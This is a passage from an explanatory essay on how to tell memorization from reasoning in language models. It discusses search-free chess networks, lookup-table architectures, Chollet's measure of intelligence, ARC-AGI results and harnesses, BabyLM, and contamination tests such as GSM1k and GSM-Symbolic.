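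Liu and colleagues also reworded the original questions without changing their meaning. The largest model answered 99 percent of the English versions correctly with a trace and 81 percent without one. They take the two checks together as evidence that the models mostly recompute their answers.

The evidence for this is only moderate. A model that doesn't repeat the old answer may give a different wrong answer, and the first check doesn't measure how often the new answer was right. Rewording rules out recall that depends on exact phrasing, but a model could still use a close duplicate of the problem from its training data, as in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues. The 81 percent is also hard to interpret, because a model that needed ten attempts to get a question right once might miss it in another ten even if the wording stayed the same.

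### Chess without search

Chess gives a cleaner test of whether a quick answer has to be a remembered one. Most strong chess programs search, examining many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play without searching. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to produce.

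The largest network, with 270 million parameters, estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest value. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, its rating against people on the website Lichess was 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was 2299.

The network is too small to hold its training data as a table. It sorts values into 128 ranges, so each estimate takes up to 7 bits and the full table up to about 107 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network can store just under one billion bits. A table would also have been of little use in most games, because only 14.7 percent of the positions in the ordinary test set had appeared in training, mostly positions from the first few moves. In a set of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33 percent of the starting positions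 had appeared in training, yet the network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles with every move correct.

Ruoss and colleagues say that the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm. Their results rule out recall of whole positions, but a large set of heuristics about things like king safety and trapped pieces could also produce good estimates in new positions. Networks with the same number of parameters but more layers generally did better, up to about 16 layers, which would make sense if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation. But four layers did worse than two, and deeper networks can also combine heuristics better.

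Tests of the same network with and without search show what extra calculation adds. The ratings in the table come from a tournament among the programs and are not comparable with the Lichess ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
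|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela. Learned evaluation can therefore be very good without making calculation unnecessary.

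The network also has weaknesses that its rating against humans only partly reflects. It receives only the current position, so it can't tell when a repeated position will lead to a draw. In a completely won game, it may rate several moves as equally certain to win and switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition and let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them seemed certain to win. A chess master who reviewed its games found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

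Human experts can also choose a good move at a glance. A strong blitz player has no time to calculate most positions and relies on years of practice. Even if much of this ability consists of remembered patterns, we call it skill because it works in positions the player has never seen, and the network has skill by the same standard.

Stockfish had never evaluated most of the positions the network encountered, so it did not do the network's thinking beforehand in the way Block said his programmers did. They had already prepared a reply to every remark the judge could make. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later network, a 15-layer model from the Leela project, also used one pass per move and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

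### Models with a lookup table inside

Some recent language models contain an actual lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University. At certain layers, the model uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in a large table. Each entry is a list of numbers learned in training. A gate compares the retrieved entries with the context and reduces their effect if they don't fit. The gate lets the most through at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

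The model retrieves the same number of entries for each token however large the table is, so a bigger table adds almost no time. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two smaller models, the models slowed by at most 2.8 percent.

To find out what the table contributes, researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The only planned difference was that one had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table, while the other used that many for ordinary computation. A third model had a larger table and more parameters in total.

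| Test | No table | Table of 5.7 billion | Table of 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

Moving recall into a table helped most on BIG-Bench Hard and least on the two tests of facts. With the table switched off after training, the model kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 percent of its reading comprehension scores. The table evidently held many of the facts, yet the model with a table scored only two points higher on TriviaQA than the model trained without one. The model without a table must have stored most of the same facts in its ordinary parameters.

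Cheng and colleagues think the table leaves more layers free for reasoning. In earlier research, a model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person and not the country. In the model with Engram, the activity in layer 5 most resembled that in about layer 12 of the model without a table. This fits their explanation, although it doesn't show that the model used the freed layers for reasoning.

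A table can't replace computation altogether. In smaller experiments, prediction was best when the table received 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that were idle for any one token, and worsened as its share grew much beyond that.

Vollmer found no benefit from a similar table. During training, both of Vollmer's models learned to close the gates. Deleting the larger model's table, which had 1.77 billion parameters, changed its loss on new text by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Vollmer also found that a programming error had applied the wrong training method to the attention layers, so the table might have been more useful in a properly trained model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, has an Engram table of 196 billion parameters, and *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with similar tables. *Lngram* (2026) reports that a model with another version of the table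 scored higher than a model of the same size on every language test tried.

These models make it harder to treat recall and reasoning as competing explanations of a good score. A model may reason better because it can recall some of what it needs instead of working it all out, like a child who knows 7 × 8 by heart.

### When token counts are informative

Since the work per token is nearly fixed, the number of tokens a model writes is a better measure of its computation than response time, which also depends on the hardware and how many other people are using it. But the token count doesn't show whether the answer depended on that computation.

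Liu and colleagues found that Nemotron-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, often stated the right answer in the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking and reflecting. A model can also write a long explanation for an answer it has recalled. In an example from *LogitTrace* (2025), a model given only a few keywords from a known problem still produced the right answer with a full chain of reasoning.

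A model can make several short attempts at a problem instead of producing one long reasoning trace. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested this on formal proofs, where a program can check which attempts succeed. On the MiniF2F problem set, one attempt per problem with full reasoning solved 34.8 percent using about 744,000 tokens in total, while several attempts without the reasoning stage solved 36.4 percent using about 190,000.

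*Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested whether models write longer traces when a problem requires more steps, using problems whose difficulty could be set exactly. Trace length was somewhat related to difficulty on problems close to the training data, but unrelated on problems with a different structure. The paper suggests that models may partly be recalling how long a solution usually is.

Comparisons with people give a more favorable result. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of tokens models wrote with the time people took on the same questions. Long questions take longer to read, and question length correlated with human response time at 0.67, so the study corrected for it. A clear relation between token count and response time remained for GPT-OSS-120B. But people and models could slow down on the same questions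 while using different methods. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, point out that a longer reasoning trace doesn't show whether a model is taking more steps or following a different internal path. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the token count a coarse measure of computational cost.

A useful test would therefore give a model pairs of questions, one published and one new, that have the same length and need the same number of steps. The tester should limit the written reasoning, count any hidden reasoning tokens, and record whether the answers are right. If the model answers the published questions immediately but needs a long reasoning trace for the new ones, it has probably stored something about the published questions. If it answers both immediately, it isn't recalling those particular answers, though it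 may be using a heuristic that works on both.

Such a test can't distinguish a general method from long practice on one type of question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. An immediate right answer is therefore more impressive from a model that has seen only a few similar problems.

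## How many examples a learner needs

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but researchers learned very little about human thinking from it. Its programmers had built the knowledge of chess into the machine. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses the case to argue that skill alone proves little, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

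Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must be good at learning, and probably at learning other things too. Chess skill misleads us when we draw the same inference about a program that acquired it in a different way.

Chollet's example of skill "bought" with data is a table that stores game situations with the best action for each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With a dense enough sample of a video game, it will play well, but more data only fills the gaps between entries and never improves the way the table generalizes. In 2019 Chollet thought that deep neural networks worked in much the same way. That claim was too sweeping, since the small network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds by a general procedure, but the argument about buying skill doesn't depend on it.

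Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

### What the formula counts

Each task contributes to a system's intelligence roughly in this proportion:

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

The full formula weights each task by how much we value it, averages over the tasks in a chosen scope, and allows for learners that succeed only some of the time. Chollet defines the last three quantities using the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program's bits that the system supplies before training. Experience is the relevant information that is still new to the system at each step of training, added up and divided by the program's length. Generalization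 difficulty is the share that neither the starting system nor the shortest program for the training cases supplies. (Chollet's wording calls this the share they explain, but the equation gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits. The learner starts with 200 of them, a lesson contains another 500, and the learner has to work out the remaining 300. Prior knowledge is 0.2 and generalization difficulty is 0.3. A fast learner absorbs the whole lesson at once, so its experience is 0.5. A slow learner absorbs only 50 bits each time it hears the lesson, so the part still new to it shrinks from 500 bits to 450, then 400, and so on. Over ten repetitions these amounts add up to 2,750 bits, or an experience of 2.75. If both reach the same skill, the fast learner scores 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the slow one 0.3/2.95, or 0.10.

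Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests.

Chollet's notion of generalization difficulty conflicts with the view that learning is compression. If the shortest program for the training cases also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and the task does not count. Chollet argues that the shortest program may discard information needed later. His example has two labeled points on a line, False at −0.75 and True at 0.15. A very short program answers True for anything above zero. The next point is −0.1 and its label is True, so the short program fails, while a longer one that stores both points and copies the nearer label succeeds. The example shows that the shortest rule can be wrong, but not that storing more is generally safer, since the longer program would have failed if the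 true boundary had been at zero.

The choice of scope matters because Chollet denies that any intelligence is universal. For example, people quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet would measure machines on tasks that people can do and care about, though he doesn't present this as the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that such efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself, which is enough to make it worth measuring.

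### A test made of grid puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of colored grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and must produce the second exactly, including its height and width. The original rules allowed three attempts.

Chollet tried to control for solvers' prior knowledge. The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of real things. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people seem to be born with. He had most of the puzzles made by hand, because a solver could otherwise work out the program that generated them. He also kept 200 of the original 1,000 private, so that developers couldn't solve those puzzles themselves and store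 the answers.

In one puzzle, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. Suppose the grid is a single row. In the first example, red moves from cell 1 to cell 5, and blue is in cell 6. "Move red four cells to the right" and "put red just to the left of blue" both fit. In the second example, red moves from cell 8 to cell 3, and blue is in cell 2, so neither rule works. "Slide red along the row until it touches blue" fits both examples. But if the test grid has red above blue, the solver also has to infer that the rule isn't limited to rows, which two examples can't prove. A person infers this quickly because people already think in terms of objects that move toward things and stop on contact.

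Machines could barely attempt the puzzles in 2019. ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the tests, lists ten models or model families that had scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 by November 20, 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but is harder for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and people without training can solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The prize contest limits the computing power each entry may use. ARC Prize reports that the 2025 winner scored 24 percent at 20 cents per puzzle. NVIDIA describes that entry as a language model with 4 billion parameters and extra training for the contest. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the contest's 85 percent target a year later, in results released on December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles. The large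 commercial models score higher still, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent on November 17, 2026.

### Small networks trained on the puzzles

Some solvers were trained without any text. One of them, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, took first place among the papers in the 2025 contest, according to ARC Prize. It has 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small language model, and applies the same small network repeatedly to revise a draft answer. In 2025 it solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

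CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses even less data. It trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle alone, looking for a short description of all the puzzle's grids. Its answer is the grid that this description produces in place of the missing one. In 2025 it solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC looks for a rule because its training rewards short descriptions, not because it is too small to memorize. A typical grid of 90 cells in ten colors takes about 300 bits, so a puzzle with three or four pairs of grids takes roughly 2,300. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could store more than a hundred such puzzles.

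These networks show that a learner can find some of the rules without training on internet text or having billions of parameters, but not that it can do so from the examples alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on about a thousand altered copies of each puzzle, with the colors swapped or the grids rotated, from which the network could learn that color and orientation usually don't matter. Liao and Gu built similar knowledge into the design of their network. In Chollet's terms, they replaced experience with prior knowledge.

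*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, goes furthest in this direction. Their solver uses no neural network. It searches for short programs with the help of hand-built detectors for core knowledge, and solves 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing each. Chollet would accept these detectors, since he recommends building core knowledge into machines. The solver needs so little computing partly because people had already decided which patterns are worth detecting.

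More recent small networks have done better. The transformer in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* matched Tiny Recursive Model after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, although it solved only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 contest. The language model that won in 2025 scored lower with about fifty times as many parameters.

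### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

The grid puzzles come with a fixed number of examples. In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the solver decides how much experience to gather and is penalized for gathering more. It plays a game on a 64 × 64 grid and is not told the rules, the controls or even the goal. It has to discover these by acting, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. *Schema* (2026) reports that the test has 25 public games, 55 that the organizers keep for their own evaluations, and 55 for the contest.

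If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the machine needs a, the machine scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap of 115 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a machine that takes 100 actions where a person took 10, and so scores 1 percent. A machine that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 percent, so aimless exploration lowers the score sharply. Later levels count for more.

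The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, h is the median among the players who completed the level. This excludes people who gave up, so on hard levels the baseline is better than the typical participant's performance.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51 percent in March 2026 and 7.78 percent in July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month. The table shows that several models were close to the maximum by autumn. Its dates and first two columns of scores come from ARC Prize's list.

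| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, listed score | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | Nov 17, 2026 | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 10, 2026 | 94.2% | 99.1% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13, 2026 | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 | Sep 2, 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% | 62.7% |

(The Standard scores for the two GPT rows are for the Astra version.)

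The last two columns differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent at reasoning effort "none", far above its best Standard result.

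The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent although the two scores came from different harnesses. This is a fair complaint about the size of the jump, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much Sol, the older model, gained from keeping its reasoning. Sol solved all six levels of one game this way, while no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

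Both harnesses supply everything needed to solve the game, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, who also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, and ARC Prize now reports results from both.

Astra learned faster than people, measured by the number of actions it took. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

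This measure does not count computation between moves, so a model can take fewer actions by doing more computation on the observations it already has. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Taking fewer actions this way is still efficient use of experience in Chollet's sense, since his formula leaves computation out, but a lookup table is limited by a different kind of efficiency.

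The games also have fixed rules, no element of chance, and a definite end. ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. According to Faisal, it plans a fourth version for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

### Words a child hears

Children and language models can be compared on language, a task that nobody designed as a test. A child who hears 20,000 words a day takes almost 14 years to hear 100 million. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words. By word count alone, children learn language far more efficiently.

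The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much of the gap better methods could close. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard tracks, which limit training to 100 million or 10 million words, and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In the first contest, the winning designs outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and simple language understanding, so this is evidence that those abilities need much less text than large models are trained on. It provides little evidence about the knowledge of history or medicine that the rest of the text supplies.

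BabyLM's word count matches a child's experience only loosely. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 percent of the first contest's text resembled what children encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. A network also usually trains on the same words several times, which Chollet would count as further experience for a slow learner. Unlike the network, a child sees what people are talking about and gets answers when she speaks.

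A small training set also gives the network's design more influence. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model trained on a child-sized amount of text is dominated by its built-in bias, meaning its architecture, training method and starting values. If such a model learns English grammar, the main reason may be that researchers tried many designs and kept the ones that suited English.

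### Evolution and pretraining

The same question arises about people, since a child who learns from few examples is a less efficient learner if evolution has already put much of the answer into the child's brain. Chollet replies that evolution can pass on only a little knowledge, and only about features of the world that are stable for a very long time. Core knowledge is ancient and we share much of it with other animals, so he thinks people can't have inherited vast amounts of specifically human knowledge.

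A rough count supports him. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of DNA. It can hold at most 6 billion bits, and it must specify the whole body. The file for an 8-billion-parameter model holds about 20 times as much. But the number of bits doesn't show how useful they are. For example, the expectation that objects don't vanish takes little space and may save an enormous amount of learning.

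Pretraining, a language model's training on general text before it meets any particular task, is harder to classify. A model that masters a new game in a few dozen moves is a very fast learner if pretraining counts as prior knowledge, but an extremely slow one if it counts as experience. Chollet's formula adds prior knowledge and experience together, but the choice still affects the score, as the slow learner in the earlier example shows. Its ten lessons counted as 2.75 when they were experience. If a tester meets this learner only after the lessons and treats everything it knows as prior knowledge, it starts with 700 of the 1,000 bits. Its prior knowledge is then 0.7 and its experience is zero, so its score rises from 0.10 to 0.43 even though the learner is the same.

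Both starting points are legitimate. Counting from the finished model shows how quickly it adapts to a new job, while judging the efficiency of the training method requires including the trillions of tokens used in training. Human players also came to ARC-AGI-3 with years of everyday experience and, in many cases, experience of other video games.

Chollet tried to avoid the difficulty by comparing only systems with similar priors. Under his 2019 rules, nobody should use such a test on a machine with much more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, that excludes every large language model. ARC Prize tests them anyway, and its results are informative about adaptation, but they are not evidence that the models needed little data overall.

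### Selecting a skill instead of learning one

Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. This may be closer to selecting a stored skill than to learning a new one. Selecting one of a million stored skills takes only 20 bits of information, and a single output grid in an ARC puzzle can carry about 300 bits. So three examples could easily be enough to identify a skill that took millions of examples to learn.

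Some experiments show more than selection. The model that coped with Patel and Pavlick's rearranged color names must have taken the new pairings from the prompt, although it still relied on relations it had learned earlier. A model is unlikely to have stored the complete solution to a private ARC-AGI-3 game, since the rules appear only as it plays, but the parts may well be familiar. When Astra played a maze game with guards and patrols in a harness that let it run code, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrol movements. A person would probably also draw on mazes and guards from other games. Recombining known parts to fit a new case is a large part of what we mean by learning quickly, so if the parts were familiar, less of the task was new, but solving it still took more than recall.

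Developers can also train a model on puzzles like those in a private test. Chollet wanted tasks for which nobody could generate new data at will, but once a format is public, people can write programs that produce millions of similar puzzles or games. Training on these makes the private puzzles familiar in kind, even though the model has never seen them. There were signs of this before scores reached their present level. The Decoder reported an analysis by the company Poetiq in which many language models did much worse on ARC puzzles that were not fully public. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed a model using the test's usual code for the colors, although the code wasn't in the prompt.

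The later scores still have value, because a model that solves private games after practicing on a million generated ones has at least learned something that transfers to new games of that type. But to call it an efficient learner, a tester also needs to know how many games it practiced on, which can't be determined from the score or the number of moves.

### Slow learners and finished skills

Chollet distinguishes the learner from the skill program, his term for the fixed procedure that the learner produces for a task. In his account, efficiency is a property of the learner. He thinks the skill program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

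A slow learner can produce an excellent procedure. The networks that grokked modular addition went over the same sums thousands of times, and at least one of them ended up with an exact general method. A second network given a copy of its parameters would add equally well without training on any examples. A solver can also learn quickly but settle on a heuristic. For example, one that saw red slide along a row in both examples might adopt a rule about rows and fail when the movement in the test grid is vertical.

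Learning from few examples is still useful evidence against one kind of memorization. A solver that gets a fourth case right after three demonstrations is not reading the answer from a table of those three, though it may have met the case in earlier training. But three examples are little evidence that the solver found the right rule. The Occam bound gives more assurance about a short program that has fitted thousands of cases than about one of the same length that has fitted three. By that measure, the slow learner's rule can be better supported, provided that its many examples differed from one another.

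Researchers can sometimes examine the skill program directly. Zeng and colleagues have language models write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, check its predictions against everything seen so far, and plan moves with it. They report that this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 percent to 95 percent in July 2026, although they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Astra's maze solver was also an ordinary program, so anyone can run it on a thousand new mazes to find out where it fails. The result doesn't depend on how many moves Astra needed to write it.

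## Altered copies of known test questions

Testers can change a question that a language model may have seen and check whether its answer changes as it should. They can do this even when the skill is not available as a separate program to run on a thousand new cases, as is true of most of a model's skills. A model that relies on a stored answer may fail to find it when the question is reworded, and may repeat it when a change in meaning has made it wrong. A model that works out the answer should avoid both errors.

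GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, has a question about 62 toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, so the answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. A tester can alter or replace the question in five ways:

| Change | Example | Right answer | What a failure may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same facts in other words and another order | 14 | Dependence on familiar wording |
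| New numbers | There are 70 toys in all | 22 | Recall of the old answer, or weak arithmetic |
| Irrelevant addition | Three of the blocks are red | 14 | A habit of using every number |
| Changed rule | All the numbers are in base eleven | 16 | A procedure tied to base ten |
| Newly written question | A problem about bus fares with as many steps | Depends on the problem | A public score that overstates the skill |

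A model that correctly answers 22 when there are 70 toys has not recalled the old answer, but it may have stored the formula for this type of question. A wrong answer is more informative if the tester records it. With 70 toys, an answer of 14 suggests that the model recalled the old answer, while 21 suggests an arithmetic error. Liu and colleagues counted repeated old answers in their study of shortened reasoning traces, but the best-known tests of this kind mainly report how many answers were right.

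### Newly written questions

GSM8K has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, and has been public since 2021. To find out how much models' high scores depended on having seen it, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a similar set, GSM1k, without using language models. The writers produced 2,108 questions, of which 1,205 passed the checks.

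The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. A second person solved each new question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped questions until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k question among five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 questions from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.

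Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new GSM1k questions than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the GSM1k questions, which it can't have done by recalling GSM8K answers.

A model without a gap may still have seen the public test. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that the strongest models had learned to solve such problems, whether or not GSM8K was in their training data. They note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

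### When a gap is too small to matter

Suppose a model gets 92 percent of 250 public questions right and 88 percent of 250 new ones. Each score is an estimate from a limited sample, and the standard error measures how much the difference between them would typically vary by chance:

√(0.92 × 0.08/250 + 0.88 × 0.12/250) ≈ 0.027.

The gap of 4 points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both kinds of question, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in seven. The gap is weak evidence of memorization, even if the two sets are equally hard. With 1,000 questions in each set, the same gap would be three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance.

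This calculation uses the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that such methods usually greatly understate the uncertainty on small tests, so the true figure may be below 1.5 standard errors. GSM1k has over 1,200 questions, and the standard error of the gap is at most about 2 points, so chance is a poor explanation for an 8-point drop.

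Altering the same 250 questions instead of writing new ones allows a better comparison. Suppose the model gets 218 questions right in both versions, 12 only in the original version, 2 only in the altered version and 18 in neither. The scores are again 92 and 88 percent. But if alteration made no difference, the 14 questions with mixed results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3 percent of the time. Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. It does not show whether the alteration itself made the questions harder.

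### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added an irrelevant statement to each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
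|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the models' scores varied more when the numbers in a question were changed than when only the names were. They suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

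The drops in the third column only weakly support this. The original scores come from 100 questions, so a score of 88 has a standard error of more than 3 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Taken together, the 25 models showed a slight tendency to do worse.

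The new questions also had larger numbers. The total in the original toy question was 62, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three arithmetic steps right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent of the time with numbers closer to the original. If other templates are similar, extra arithmetic errors could account for most of this model's 5.9-point drop.

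Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it set up the problems correctly but calculated badly. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drops in Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B except patterns learned in training. They treat all of these explanations as hypotheses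 because they tested only the models' behavior. The models are small and old by current standards.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem should solve every copy of it that changes only the names, so an inconsistent model is suspicious even if its average score stays the same. Gemma2-9B was inconsistent when only the names changed, and differences in arithmetic can't easily explain that.

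They are right that averages can hide inconsistency, but an inconsistent model is not necessarily recalling answers. A model that applied a general method but made random mistakes would also solve some copies and fail others.

### Irrelevant additions

By contrast, every model did significantly worse when an irrelevant statement was added, as the large drops in the last column show. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

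Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement, before asking the altered one. This did not help models such as Llama3-8B, although some weaker models improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them.

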